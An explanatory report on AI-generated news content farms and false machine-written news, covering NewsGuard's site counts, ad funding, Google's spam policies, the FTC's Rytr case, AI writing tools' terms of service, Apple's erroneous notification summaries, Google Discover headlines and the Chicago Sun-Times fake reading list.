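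*‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), an EFF blog post that Techdirt republished with credit, describes EFF's attempts to complain to the site. EFF wrote to the contacts listed there and got no answer, although the site advertises "timely, factual reporting grounded in verifiable sources". On 9 June, after those attempts, the site published quotations from "Executive Director Jared Cohen", another EFF staffer who does not exist. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone read the complaint, because the result would be the same if the operator did not care or if software wrote the next article without access to the inbox.

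The site also had no need to invent quotations, because EFF's licence lets anyone reuse its original text for free as long as they credit EFF.

EFF's legal position is weaker than Dave Fanning's. An invented person has no reputation to lose, and a made-up quotation defames EFF only if it makes the organisation look bad. Most of the harm is that readers and editors who see false EFF quotations may start to doubt the real ones, which is harder to sue over.

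Complaining to a company further along the pipeline does not help much. On its help page about removing content from Google News, Google advises people who did not publish the content to contact the publisher and ask it to contact Google. The page also explains how to report an issue, but the main advice sends a person in EFF's position back to a publisher that does not answer its email. EFF ends its article by recommending guides that teach readers to spot false news, and regrets that the work falls on them.

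### Counting the sites

NewsGuard has counted AI content farms since 2023. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, its analysts found the first 49 by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and then running text classification software on the sites. This method misses operators who delete phrases such as "As an AI language model" before publishing, or who use a model that no longer produces them.

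| Date | Sites on NewsGuard's list | How its analysts found them |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 | Searches for typical chatbot phrases, then text classification |
| June 2023 | 217 | Mostly articles that still contained chatbot error messages |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | Detection software from the company Pangram Labs, then human review |
| Early September 2026 | 3,749 | Heading of the updated tracker |

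The tracker itself, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, covers sites in 16 languages and applies four criteria:

1. AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
2. Strong evidence shows that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that human journalists wrote it.
4. The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

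When NewsGuard (2026) launched a commercial data service for advertisers in March, it listed three of its four criteria for a content farm, leaving out the one about human oversight. A newsroom whose editors check every machine draft but never tell readers that they use AI would count as a content farm under the three criteria but not under all four. NewsGuard gave the same total, 3,006, with both lists, so it is not clear which definition its analysts apply.

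NewsGuard also said that its list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month and had more than doubled in a year. Doubling to 3,006 means adding at least 1,500 sites in twelve months, or about 125 a month, and the rise to 3,749 by early September is roughly 130 a month. The counts depend at least partly on how hard NewsGuard looked, and the rate of 300 to 500 may describe a burst after the new software arrived, when it found sites that had existed for some time. Sites that closed may also have left the list.

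Jean-Marc Manach, the French journalist who explained the trade in backlinks, has counted far more sites. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how, in early 2024, automatic alerts from Google began sending him to news sites he had never heard of, whose journalists turned out not to exist. The sites' articles were translations from outlets such as *Politico* and *Euronews*, or AI paraphrases of real reporting. His count of French-language sites rose from 4,000 in 2025 to more than 15,000 by July 2026. That is about four times NewsGuard's latest figure for all languages, so NewsGuard's list looks like a minimum.

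Manach also found that fewer than 300 operators run most of these sites, through large networks that link to one another. This may be the more useful finding, because the audit of answer engines described in the first section suggested that blocking the biggest domains would hardly help. If French practice is typical, a company that could identify operators would have a few hundred targets instead of many thousands.

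Graphite, a search marketing company, took a random sample of 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and counted an article as AI-generated if software attributed more than half of it to AI. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports the result as 52%, with a peak in November 2024 and slower growth afterward. Graphite repeated the study in early 2026 with three detectors instead of two and found 50%. These figures don't measure how much of what people read is AI-generated. In Graphite's separate study of search results, only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google were AI-generated.

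All of these numbers depend on imperfect detection software. If it misses a fraction *m* of machine-written articles and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, a true machine-written share *p* will show up as *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. For example, if it misses 10% and wrongly flags 2%, a true share of 50% appears as 46%, which is close to the true figure. But the same 2% would be far too high for deciding which sites to punish. If each honest site faced that risk, a scan of 100,000 of them would wrongly flag 2,000, more than half as many sites as NewsGuard has on its list. Testing several articles per site reduces the problem, unless the site's house style is what misleads the software. NewsGuard's human review is therefore essential. Detectors also can't settle how to classify an article that a person drafted and a model polished, or the reverse.

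### How advertising pays for the sites

Some content farms exist to spread propaganda. NewsGuard attributes 358 of the 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that builds imitation local newspapers. Many of the others make money from programmatic advertising.

When software buys advertising space on a content farm for a bank, the bid request usually includes the site's address. The bank's marketing staff would see that address only in a report on where their advertisements ran, and MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* reports that brands often do not review all of these placements. The staff can give the software a list of sites to avoid, but someone has to add each new site to it.

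In May and June 2023, NewsGuard analysts in the United States, Germany, France and Italy looked for advertisements from companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) reports 393 advertisements from 141 brands on 55 of the 217 sites then on the list. Every advertisement appeared beside an article that contained a chatbot error message, so probably no editor had read the page. Some appeared beside a headline that began "Sorry, as an AI language model". NewsGuard still cited the figure of 141 brands in 2026, without saying that it dated from 2023.

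Most of these sites were just of poor quality, but one carried advertisements for a global bank and a Japanese carmaker and offered advice under headings such as "How can you prevent cancer naturally". NewsGuard wrote to 40 of the brands, and the four that replied declined to comment.

Google had served 356 of the 393 advertisements, although its own policy bars its advertisements from pages with "spammy automatically-generated content". Because Google runs the largest exchange, its high share was expected and does not prove that it was laxer than its competitors. But it shows that the policy was not working on pages whose headlines showed that they were machine-generated. NewsGuard sent Google four emails. Google asked for more context and received it, but had not answered when the study appeared, as Euronews (2023) also reported.

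Publishing in bulk can bring in money even when almost nobody reads each article. MIT Technology Review gives the average price of a programmatic advertisement as $1.21 per thousand views in January 2023, and Google has said that website owners who use AdSense, its advertising product, keep about 68% of what advertisers spend. One site in NewsGuard's study published about 1,200 articles a day. If each article had only ten readers and each reader saw five advertisements, advertisers would pay about $73 a day and the owner would receive about $49. At that rate, 404 Media's reporter would have recovered the $365.63 cost of an automated news site in about a week, apart from running costs. On the same assumptions, 50 million page views a month would earn the owner about $200,000. Brown Brothers Media's real income may have been very different, since advertising prices vary widely and depend partly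 on who a site's readers are.

Nobody seems to know how much advertising money goes to AI content farms. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* cites an estimate by the Association of National Advertisers that large brands spend $13 billion a year on sites built mainly to carry advertising, but that category is much broader than AI content farms and existed before AI writing.

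In October 2025 a content farm called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard found advertisements on the page from Expedia, AT&T, Priceline, GoDaddy and Google-owned YouTube. In an August 2026 briefing for advertisers, NewsGuard charged that the big advertising technology companies cannot keep even their own brands off such pages. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells lists of sites to avoid, which advertisers can use in buying platforms such as The Trade Desk.

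### Google's spam policies and what they caught

In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. It applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. AI text is therefore allowed, and Google has to judge why a page exists, which software can only infer from signs such as volume, repetition and copying. The policy fitted Brown Brothers Media well, because publishing several slight variations on one story does little for readers but raises the chance that one will rank.

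BNN Breaking almost vanished from Google's results that same month. But Brown Brothers Media publicly boasted of its traffic in May 2025, when the policy was already in force, and its sites stayed near the top of Google News until Futurism published in September 2026.

Clickout Media, a British company, bought news websites to exploit their standing with Google and promote online casinos, a practice search specialists call parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). At some of the sites, it dismissed journalists and replaced them with AI-powered writers. According to Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, the trade magazine *Press Gazette* exposed the business on 25 March 2026, and Google then removed some of the sites from its results.

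In both cases, Google acted after journalists had investigated and published their findings. This record is one-sided, however, because journalists don't report on sites that Google's software removes on their first day. Graphite's figures suggest that a good deal of machine-written content is filtered out, because it makes up about half of the articles that appear online but about a seventh of those that rank in search. Some of the gap may instead exist because few people link to content farms.

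Investigators have found most of the trouble outside search. Brown Brothers Media succeeded in Google News. The sites Manach identified spread through Google Discover, and the operation that HUMAN Security observed also relied on it. Jordaan reports that some false stories on Discover have reached millions of people and earned considerable advertising revenue. A manipulative headline is much more likely to succeed in a feed than in search results, where it appears beside the outlets the site copied.

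Removing a site from search does not necessarily end its advertising income. Google can also close the operator's AdSense account, which is in principle more effective because it stops the payments wherever the readers come from. But Google does not publish a list of the sites it has removed from search or cut off from advertising, so outsiders cannot check whether one penalty leads to the other.

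Video platforms rely more heavily on withholding money. YouTube bars mass-produced and repetitive videos from earning advertising revenue under a rule it has called "inauthentic content" since July 2025, so a channel can lose its income and keep its videos online. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found a coordinated network that used synthetic presenters, fabricated headlines and machine-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026 one of its channels, Expert News, claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Meta announced in July 2025 that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work would lose reach and, temporarily, their income. It said that in the first half of that year it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators and had acted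 against some 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. Neither figure shows how much of the material was machine-made.

### Complaints from legitimate publishers

Critics say Google is slow and will not explain its decisions. Google has long defended its lack of explanation by saying that details would teach spammers how to avoid its rules. This argument has some merit, but it only justifies hiding how detection works, not the names of sites already caught. When a Google employee penalises a site, Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for website owners. It does not notify the newspaper whose stories the site copied, so the newspaper has to keep searching to find out whether Google has acted.

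Other publishers say they are the ones Google has hurt. Giant Freakin Robot, an independent entertainment site that relied mainly on programmatic advertising, closed after losing its traffic from Google. Hello Partner summarises an account by the site's founder, Josh Tyler, of a meeting at Google's headquarters. Tyler said Google made clear that it was prioritising larger brands, offered no advice on how to recover and was vague about when a future update might help. The site announced its closure less than a week later. This is one disappointed publisher's account, and traffic can fall for many reasons.

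Still, if Google does favour established names, Brown Brothers Media's business makes sense. A new independent site has to earn Google's confidence slowly, while a company with money can buy *Space Daily* and use the confidence that other people earned. Google's policy on site reputation is meant to stop outsiders from exploiting another site's standing. It fits a newspaper that rents part of its website to a casino advertiser, but it is harder to apply to a company that buys the whole publication. It also catches newspapers that let a partner run a section of discount codes or product reviews. Newspapers regard these sections as legitimate income at a time when they have little of it, but Google demotes them on the grounds that readers and rankings credit the partner's pages with a reputation the newspaper earned elsewhere.

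Shortly after *Press Gazette* exposed Clickout Media, Google removed the article from its search results because of a bogus copyright complaint. By 30 June 2026, Google had also removed a second article about the company, after an entity calling itself DRF Corp claimed that *Press Gazette* had copied its content "word for word", including pictures. Google restored the second article by 2 July, according to *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026).

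American law explains much of this. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a search engine from damages if it promptly removes a link after receiving a notice in the proper form. Google therefore has a strong reason to act on a copyright complaint before anyone has proved it, but no such reason to act when EFF reports an invented executive director. An anonymous company could briefly hide accurate reporting about a content farm with one false notice, while EFF could not get a reply to a true complaint.

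Better information about who runs these sites would help with both kinds of mistake. Operators can easily escape a penalty on a domain by starting another site, as BNN's operators tried to do when they started TrimFeed within about a week. A domain penalty also falls on the archive of a site like *Space Daily*. A penalty on the operator would follow the people responsible to their next site. Google already has part of the information it needs, because it cannot pay an AdSense account without a name and a way to send the money. Advertising exchanges publish a file called sellers.json that identifies the businesses they pay, so that advertisers can see where their money goes, but Google lets its account holders keep their names out of it.

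## Rytr: when the writing tool is held responsible

When an operator cannot be found, the company that sold it the writing software often can be. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tried to hold one such company responsible for what customers could do with the text its software produced. The company, Rytr, sells an AI writing assistant by subscription. It settled, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the settlement and declared that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation. The case concerned product reviews, but Rytr's software also wrote articles and blog posts, and a tool that rewrites news raises the same legal question.

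### What Rytr sold

Rytr offered 43 "use cases", each a form for generating a particular kind of text. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a customer chose a language and a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", typed a name and a title, and received up to three versions of the text to copy and post elsewhere. Free accounts had a limit on the amount of text, which a $29 monthly plan removed. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

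The software invented details that users had not provided. One user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review from a delighted owner who said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another asked about "this roofing company near me" and received a review that began "I am a roofer by trade". The FTC concluded that such details would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them.

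Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 630 had each generated more than 100. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews for particular packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022.

A customer could spend at most $348 a year at Rytr's listed prices, so if all the revenue came from subscriptions, Rytr had at least 10,900 paying customers, and the 630 heavy users were less than 6% of them. That supports Rytr's claim to be a general writing tool. It does not show that people used the review feature honestly, because the FTC did not report how many customers had used it for only a review or two.

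### Supplying the means of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Rytr gave its reviews only to customers who had asked for them, so it had not deceived any shopper itself. The FTC therefore relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public.

Ferguson (2024), one of the commissioners who voted against the case, traced the theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922) in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. A clothing company had falsely labelled its goods as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held the company responsible anyway, because the shops' customers did not know.

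The FTC's second charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC argued that shoppers could not tell Rytr's reviews from real ones, that honest businesses would lose sales, and that the feature had practically no legitimate use.

MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* reports that about five weeks earlier, the FTC had issued a rule banning businesses from buying fake reviews, including machine-written ones. In the Rytr case, the FTC went beyond the businesses that use fake reviews and charged the company that supplies the text. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the FTC and said fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that tolerate or assist them.

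The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a consent order that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoting a service for that purpose. Rytr also had to keep records and report on its compliance. The order would normally last 20 years and did not include a fine. Rytr could still have sold a general tool that could write a review when asked. It had already withdrawn its review feature when the FTC announced the case. The Commission made the order final on 16 December 2024.

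### The dissenting commissioners

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two of the five commissioners, voted against both the complaint and the order. Ferguson argued that courts had traditionally applied the theory to only two kinds of supplier. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no honest purpose, such as mislabelled art or punch boards made for illegal lotteries. Others wrote misleading sales material that others down the chain repeated, as in pyramid schemes. Rytr had made no misleading statement, and its tool could help honest customers as well as dishonest ones. Ferguson wrote that, on the FTC's reasoning, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would break the law too.

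He compared the case with *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of video recorders as copyright infringement, because people could also use them lawfully. He also thought that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatened free speech.

Ferguson accepted that the seller of a product with both legitimate and deceptive uses is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), an appeals court held a clockmaker liable after it licensed its famous trademark to a firm, knew the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

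In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) focused on harm. The FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted a Rytr review, and she thought it had treated first drafts as finished reviews. A dog owner who read the invented line about shedding might remember that the dog was in fact shedding more, and write a better review.

The missing evidence weakened the FTC's case. The agency had some of the text that Rytr generated and could have searched review sites for it. But Holyoak's dog owner is a poor model for a subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews of moving services, and the law covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury. Those numbers strongly suggest that some customers were preparing to deceive people. They are weaker evidence of what Rytr knew, which is what mattered under Ferguson's test.

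### What the FTC left of the theory

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside in full, with Rytr's consent. They reasoned in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had never described a violation, and that the original order therefore burdened the industry without protecting anyone.

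One step in that reasoning is doubtful. The two commissioners wrote that the complaint acknowledged an honest use for the tool, creating an editable first draft. But the paragraph they cited alleges only that Rytr's software produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". The idea of an honest first draft came from the dissents.

The Commission did keep the theory for cases where a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use the product to break the law. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculation about later misuse. No court ruled on either version of the case, so a future Commission could try the broader theory again.

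The narrower theory may still reach some suppliers of automated news software. Rytr's customers copied the text by hand, and the FTC did not allege that the company knew where it went. A supplier whose software posts directly to a customer's site can know that the text was published, and an honest customer has no draft stage at which to correct it. Some products are designed to post directly. CodeCanyon's sales page for *Newsomatic*, a WordPress plugin with 3,184 sales, promotes it for "self-updating and monetizable News Sites". Etruel's *WPeMatico GPT Spinner* advertises an add-on that rewrites every imported post, finds or generates a picture, and continues "without any manual intervention".

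Such a plugin is not inherently deceptive, since someone could use it to publish match results or weather reports from a feed they have permission to use. The FTC would have to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, what a customer was doing with it. Even a successful case would not compensate someone harmed by a false article, because private individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

### What the terms of service provide

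Suppliers deal with their customers' mistakes mainly through contracts. Writesonic's *Terms of Service* cover a marketing platform that writes content and helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, and Agility Writer's *Terms of Service* cover an article generator. Ranket writes articles and posts them to customers' websites, and Coosto offers an AI text generator for social media posts.

Two better-known companies have similar clauses. Grammarly's *Terms of Service* (2024) treat generated text as the user's data and the user's responsibility. According to ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation*, an entry in a database of online contracts, customers of the writing service Writer must cover the company's losses if someone else makes a claim against it.

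| Question | Writesonic | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the output? | The customer, subject to other people's rights in the underlying material | The customer, at Agility Writer |
| Who warrants that it is accurate? | Nobody; the customer alone must evaluate it | Nobody at Ranket; at Writer the customer alone must evaluate it, as ConductAtlas records |
| Who indemnifies whom? | The customer defends Writesonic against claims over output it distributes; Writesonic's own promise to defend customers excludes output | The customer indemnifies Coosto and Writer |
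| What about unreviewed text? | The customer must evaluate output before publishing it | Ranket publishes without human review unless the customer turns on an approval step |

The ownership clause also helps the supplier argue that the words are the customer's. Writesonic's liability to a customer is capped at the last twelve months' fees for most claims, while the customer's duty to defend Writesonic has no cap. A customer who paid $30 a month could recover at most $360 on such a claim, but might have to pay Writesonic's entire bill for a defamation suit.

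Ranket's terms provide for automatic publishing and make the customer assume the risk. The company also enrols eligible customers, unless they opt out, in a network that trades backlinks inside the generated articles, so an article that nobody has read can promote another customer's site.

A few companies own many of the tools, so one change of terms could have a wide effect. Learneo's terms of service cover sites including QuillBot, Spinbot, paraphrasing-tool.com and free-article-spinner.com.

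### A false article about a bakery

Suppose health inspectors close a restaurant for two days. The local newspaper reports this and adds that Marta Lind's bakery, next door, passed its inspection. A plugin on a site called Harbour Daily imports the story and sends it to a writing service. The service returns "Inspectors close Marta Lind's bakery after finding rats", and the plugin posts it while the site's owner is asleep. By the end of the week, a hotel has cancelled its bread order. Lind writes to the address on the site and gets no reply.

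She then writes to the writing service. Suppose its terms match Writesonic's. The service replies that the article belongs to its customer, who was responsible for checking it, and suggests that she contact the customer, who has not answered her. She points out that the terms forbid customers to generate defamatory content and allow the service to suspend those who do. The service may well suspend Harbour Daily, but she cannot sue to enforce the rule, because the contract gives no rights to outsiders.

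The contract also cannot take away any right Lind has, because she never agreed to it. If a builder and a landlord agree that the builder is not responsible for falling tiles, a passer-by injured by a tile can still sue the builder. Lind's claim against the writing service depends on defamation law, particularly on whether the service published the sentence or only supplied a tool. She would argue that its model invented the claim about rats. The service would answer that its customer chose the feed and switched on automatic posting. The law on this point is unsettled.

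If she won $40,000, the writing service would owe her all of it, because the limit on liability applies only between the service and its customer. The indemnity would then let the service demand the money from Harbour Daily's owner. If the owner had disappeared, the service would bear the loss, so the indemnity is worth little against an operator like BNN Breaking.

The terms could still matter as evidence, because a warning that output may be inaccurate shows that the service foresaw the danger, though the service would present it as proof of care. Harbour Daily's readers never saw that warning, whereas disclaimers were shown beside Google's summaries in the German cases and to chatbot users in American defamation suits.

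Lind's letter also gives the writing service knowledge it may not have had. If the service keeps supplying Harbour Daily and the site publishes another false story, the service will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to expect one. It could avoid much of this trouble by requiring approval before publication, an option Ranket already offers its customers. Some owners would approve everything without reading it, but Lind's lawyer would at least have a record that a person decided to publish.

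## False AI text under a news organisation's name

BNN Breaking and the content farms put machine-written text on sites that few readers had any reason to trust. Other companies have put it under the names of trusted newspapers and broadcasters whose newsrooms did not write it. A familiar name makes a false sentence more convincing. Using the name this way also gives the news organisation a reason to complain and sometimes a legal claim.

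### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United Kingdom. One feature summarises several notifications in a single short alert on the lock screen. That week, some iPhone owners saw an alert from the BBC's app that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* notes that the rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. Anyone who had already heard either of those stories had a reason to believe the false claim about Mangione.

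A screenshot in BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows that the BBC's own alert was about an "angry outburst outside court" by the "CEO shooting suspect". Apple has not explained how its software turned this into the false summary. The original contains a shooting and Mangione's name, and the software may have dropped the words that connect them to fit a four-word summary. An earlier mistake fits this guess. On 21 November The New York Times reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Apple's summary of the newspaper's alerts read "Netanyahu arrested".

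A journalist at ProPublica had posted a screenshot of that alert, but the BBC could not verify it. Such alerts are hard to verify because Apple's software writes the summaries on the phone, from whichever alerts have piled up there, so two people with the same app may see different text, and the publisher sees neither. A newspaper can correct a mistake on its website on the same page, but the BBC could only have sent its readers another alert, which Apple's software might also have summarised.

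The BBC complained at once, and Apple declined to comment. On 3 January 2025 Apple's software attributed two more false stories to the BBC: that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when the final had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. In its first formal response, on 6 January, Apple said that the summaries were optional and still in testing, and promised an update to make clearer which text was a summary. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". The objection is sound, because even readers who know that Apple's software wrote a sentence would have to open the original alerts to check whether it is true, and then the summary has saved them no time.

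Apple turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about a month after the BBC complained and after a Washington Post columnist reported another error. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* calls this a rare U-turn. Apple does not appear to have sent a correction to anyone who saw a false alert.

The suspension lasted until September 2025, when Apple released iOS 26, a new version of the iPhone's software. AppleInsider reported that in the test version, only the news and entertainment category had a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes a permanent line, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", on each news summary, and a one-time prompt asking the user whether to continue. The feature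 remains in iOS 27, the current version. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the user turns it on and chooses which notifications it covers.

The new summaries may well be better. A month after they returned, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of controversy. Its writer had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps under the old version, and recalled none since. That comparison relies on one person's memory, but another alert as wrong as the Mangione one would probably have made the news.

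AI summaries can distort a news story in small ways, such as through the details they emphasise. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, tested Apple's model on 200 machine-generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when that person was white, 64% when the person was Black, and more than 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. Even if every summary were accurate, a reader would still blame the newspaper for the emphasis.

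### Google Discover's headlines

Apple condensed publishers' alerts, while Google replaced publishers' headlines in Discover. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Google was testing machine-written headlines there, often only four words long. Android Authority quoted one that read "BG3 players exploit children" above an article about the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*. The examples below come from 9to5Google, The Decoder and the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

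| What the publisher reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| 9to5Google: a more powerful wireless charger usually makes little difference, so buy the "slower" one | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" |
| Ars Technica: do not expect Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to cost what a console costs | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| PCMag: the opposite of Google's headline | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |
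| One AMD graphics card outsold Nvidia's whole RTX 50 series at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |

The AMD headline is the easiest to defend, since the others are wrong and it only leaves out that the sales were from one shop. But that omission turns a minor fact into a claim about the whole market.

Readers had little chance of knowing that Google had written these headlines. MobileSyrup (2025) found that an AI notice appeared only after the reader tapped "See more". The notice warned that AI could make mistakes but did not specify whether AI had generated the headline, the summary or both. The Decoder adds that the new headlines were the kind of clickbait that Google tells publishers to avoid in its rules for Discover.

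In December, Google called the headlines "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", meant to help people grasp articles more quickly. In January 2026 it told The Verge that they were now a feature, which "performs well for user satisfaction". Satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy, because somebody who reads "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls on may be satisfied despite being misinformed.

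Google has also argued that the headlines are only titles for "trending topics". That would be reasonable for a card that gathers stories from several outlets, because no single outlet's headline would fit them all. But the *Columbia Journalism Review* observed in April 2026 that many of the cards link to just one story. Readers will naturally assume that the publisher wrote the headline on such a card.

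By then Google had also tested rewritten headlines in its search results. A Verge headline about Microsoft renaming its AI assistant became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the *Review* that a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article's page, and that it did not plan to roll the feature out. Search Engine Journal reports that any wider launch might not use generative AI. Publishers have some reason to be sceptical, because the Discover headlines went from small experiment to feature in about a month.

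Apple withdrew its summaries and Google kept its headlines in Discover, perhaps because the BBC could use its front page to embarrass Apple, while most publishers depend too much on Google's traffic to challenge it. "It feels almost like all control is being taken away," said Shelby Blackley of *The Athletic*, who works on getting its articles found through search. The known Discover errors were also about gadgets, games and drones, and none accused a specific person of a crime. If one did, Google would struggle to claim protection under Section 230, which covers information provided by somebody else.

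### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a special section called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". Its reading list recommended novels by well-known authors, but more than half of the books did not exist, including the first, *Tidewater Dreams*, which was attributed to Isabel Allende. The section also appeared in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

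The author, Chicago freelancer Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and had not checked what it produced. He was working for King Features, a syndicator that sells ready-made articles and comics to many newspapers and belongs to the media company Hearst. The *Sun-Times* circulation department, which handles sales and delivery, licensed the section. In a statement quoted by the pop culture site Popverse, the newspaper admitted that the section ran "without review from our editorial team".

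As in the Fanning case, a machine produced false text, a company with a licence distributed it, and a trusted outlet published it without reading it. The aftermath was very different. Buscaglia admitted the mistake to 404 Media, called it obvious and did not try to excuse it.

In its first statement, in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, the newspaper stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section, but called the errors unacceptable. A fuller statement followed the same day. Popverse thought the newspaper was happily pushing the blame onto King Features, and the wording partly supports that. But Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, also accepted some of the blame. In a statement quoted in Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There's Just One Problem*,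 Bell said it was "equally unacceptable that we did not make it clear to readers" that the section came from outside the newsroom. King Features said the freelancer, Buscaglia, had not disclosed using AI. It had fired Buscaglia by 22 May, when Fortune (2025) carried the story, four days after the section was published.

Everyone in this chain used a real name and could be reached by email. Each also knew who came next, because King Features had hired Buscaglia and the *Sun-Times* had a contract with King Features. Fanning's solicitors, by contrast, never got a reply from BNN. The error was also easy to prove, because anyone could check in a minute whether a famous novelist had written a particular book, without needing a company's logs.

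The *Sun-Times* also risked fairly little by admitting the mistake. The list defamed nobody, and Allende would have had little to gain from suing over a nonexistent novel attributed to her. Silence would have cost the newspaper more, because subscribers could have cancelled. More staff might not have prevented the error. A fifth of the newspaper's employees had accepted buyouts two months earlier, but the circulation department bought the section, which would probably have bypassed a full newsroom as well.

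Newsrooms make similar mistakes with their own AI tools. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, includes a quotation that The New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. The quotation was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he had not used. Apple's software had similarly attributed false AI text to the newspaper.

### The EBU and BBC study of AI assistants

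These errors came to light because somebody noticed them, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tried to measure the problem in AI assistants. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The criteria included accuracy and sourcing.

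The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some problem, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EBU and BBC report that sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. This category includes false claims credited to a broadcaster, but a companion guide by the EBU and BBC also lists invented links, unverifiable claims and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. False claims credited to a broadcaster must therefore appear in fewer than 31% of answers.

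Gemini accounted for much of that figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Each of the other assistants was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini contributed 18 of the 31 percentage points, and the other three averaged about 17%. A reader's chance of seeing a misattributed claim therefore depended heavily on which assistant they used.

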